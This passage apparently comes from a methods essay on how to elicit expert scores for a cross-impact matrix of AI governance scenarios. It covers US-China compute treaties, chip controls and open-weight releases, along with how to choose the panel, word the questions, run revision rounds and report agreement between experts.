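A real elicitation for the four AI governance descriptors would be fairly small. The 74 scores form 30 judgment groups, each covering one state's effect on another descriptor. At the pace of the survey by Bohnet and colleagues, one person could probably complete them all in under an hour. If the organisers had to divide the work, they should give each expert whole columns instead of rows, so that differences in emphasis cancel out.

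A panel of about 20 people would allow comparisons between groups. It should include specialists in export controls, chip production, verification and arms control, people who decide whether to publish models, and researchers on American and Chinese policy. Chinese participants are particularly important because several scores concern how China would respond to American decisions. The organisers should also publish who has worked with whom, since many existing studies share advisers and assumptions.

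The questions should specify the period, the kind of treaty and the direct effect they concern. One could read, "Suppose that from 2027 to 2030 the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 operations but let people use existing models. Does this directly make it more or less likely that someone publishes the weights of a model only months behind the best one, and how strongly?" Experts should then answer the same question for a treaty that confines frontier models to approved chips. They should give a reason and a confidence level for each answer and, instead of entering an unexplained zero, choose "no effect", "effects that cancel" or "don't know".

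Each expert should first score the matrix alone. The organisers could then share the anonymous scores and reasons, hold a discussion and let the experts revise their scores. Keeping the scores and reasons from both rounds would help show whether experts changed their scores because of new arguments or only to conform. A few different AI models could also score the matrix separately, but the organisers should report those scores apart from the panel's and count repeated runs of one model as a single rater.

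Distance could make it harder to run a panel drawn from several countries. *Asiantuntija-arvioiden määrittäminen todennäköisyyspohjaiseen ristivaikutusarviointiin* (Lyly, 2020) is a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University on eliciting expert judgments for probabilistic cross-impact analysis. Lyly expects larger studies to take much more time and effort and to be difficult to run remotely.

The organisers could also ask the experts for forecasts that can soon be checked, such as the number of export licences or model releases in the next few months. They could then see whether the more accurate forecasters scored the matrix differently, though someone who forecasts these events well may not understand treaties.

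The organisers should publish every individual matrix and the share of matrices in which each combination is consistent, not just an average. They should also report how often pairs of experts agree on the sign of an influence. For example, if eight of 12 experts think that unilateral controls promote open release, two think they hinder it and two see no effect, only 30 of the 66 pairs agree. Reporting that two-thirds of the panel supported a positive score would make agreement seem much stronger.

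The organisers should publish the matrices before the new American rule on remote access takes full effect on 17 February 2027. Experts who disagree about whether chip controls encourage open release could then predict, before that date, which developers will publish more of their best models and by when.
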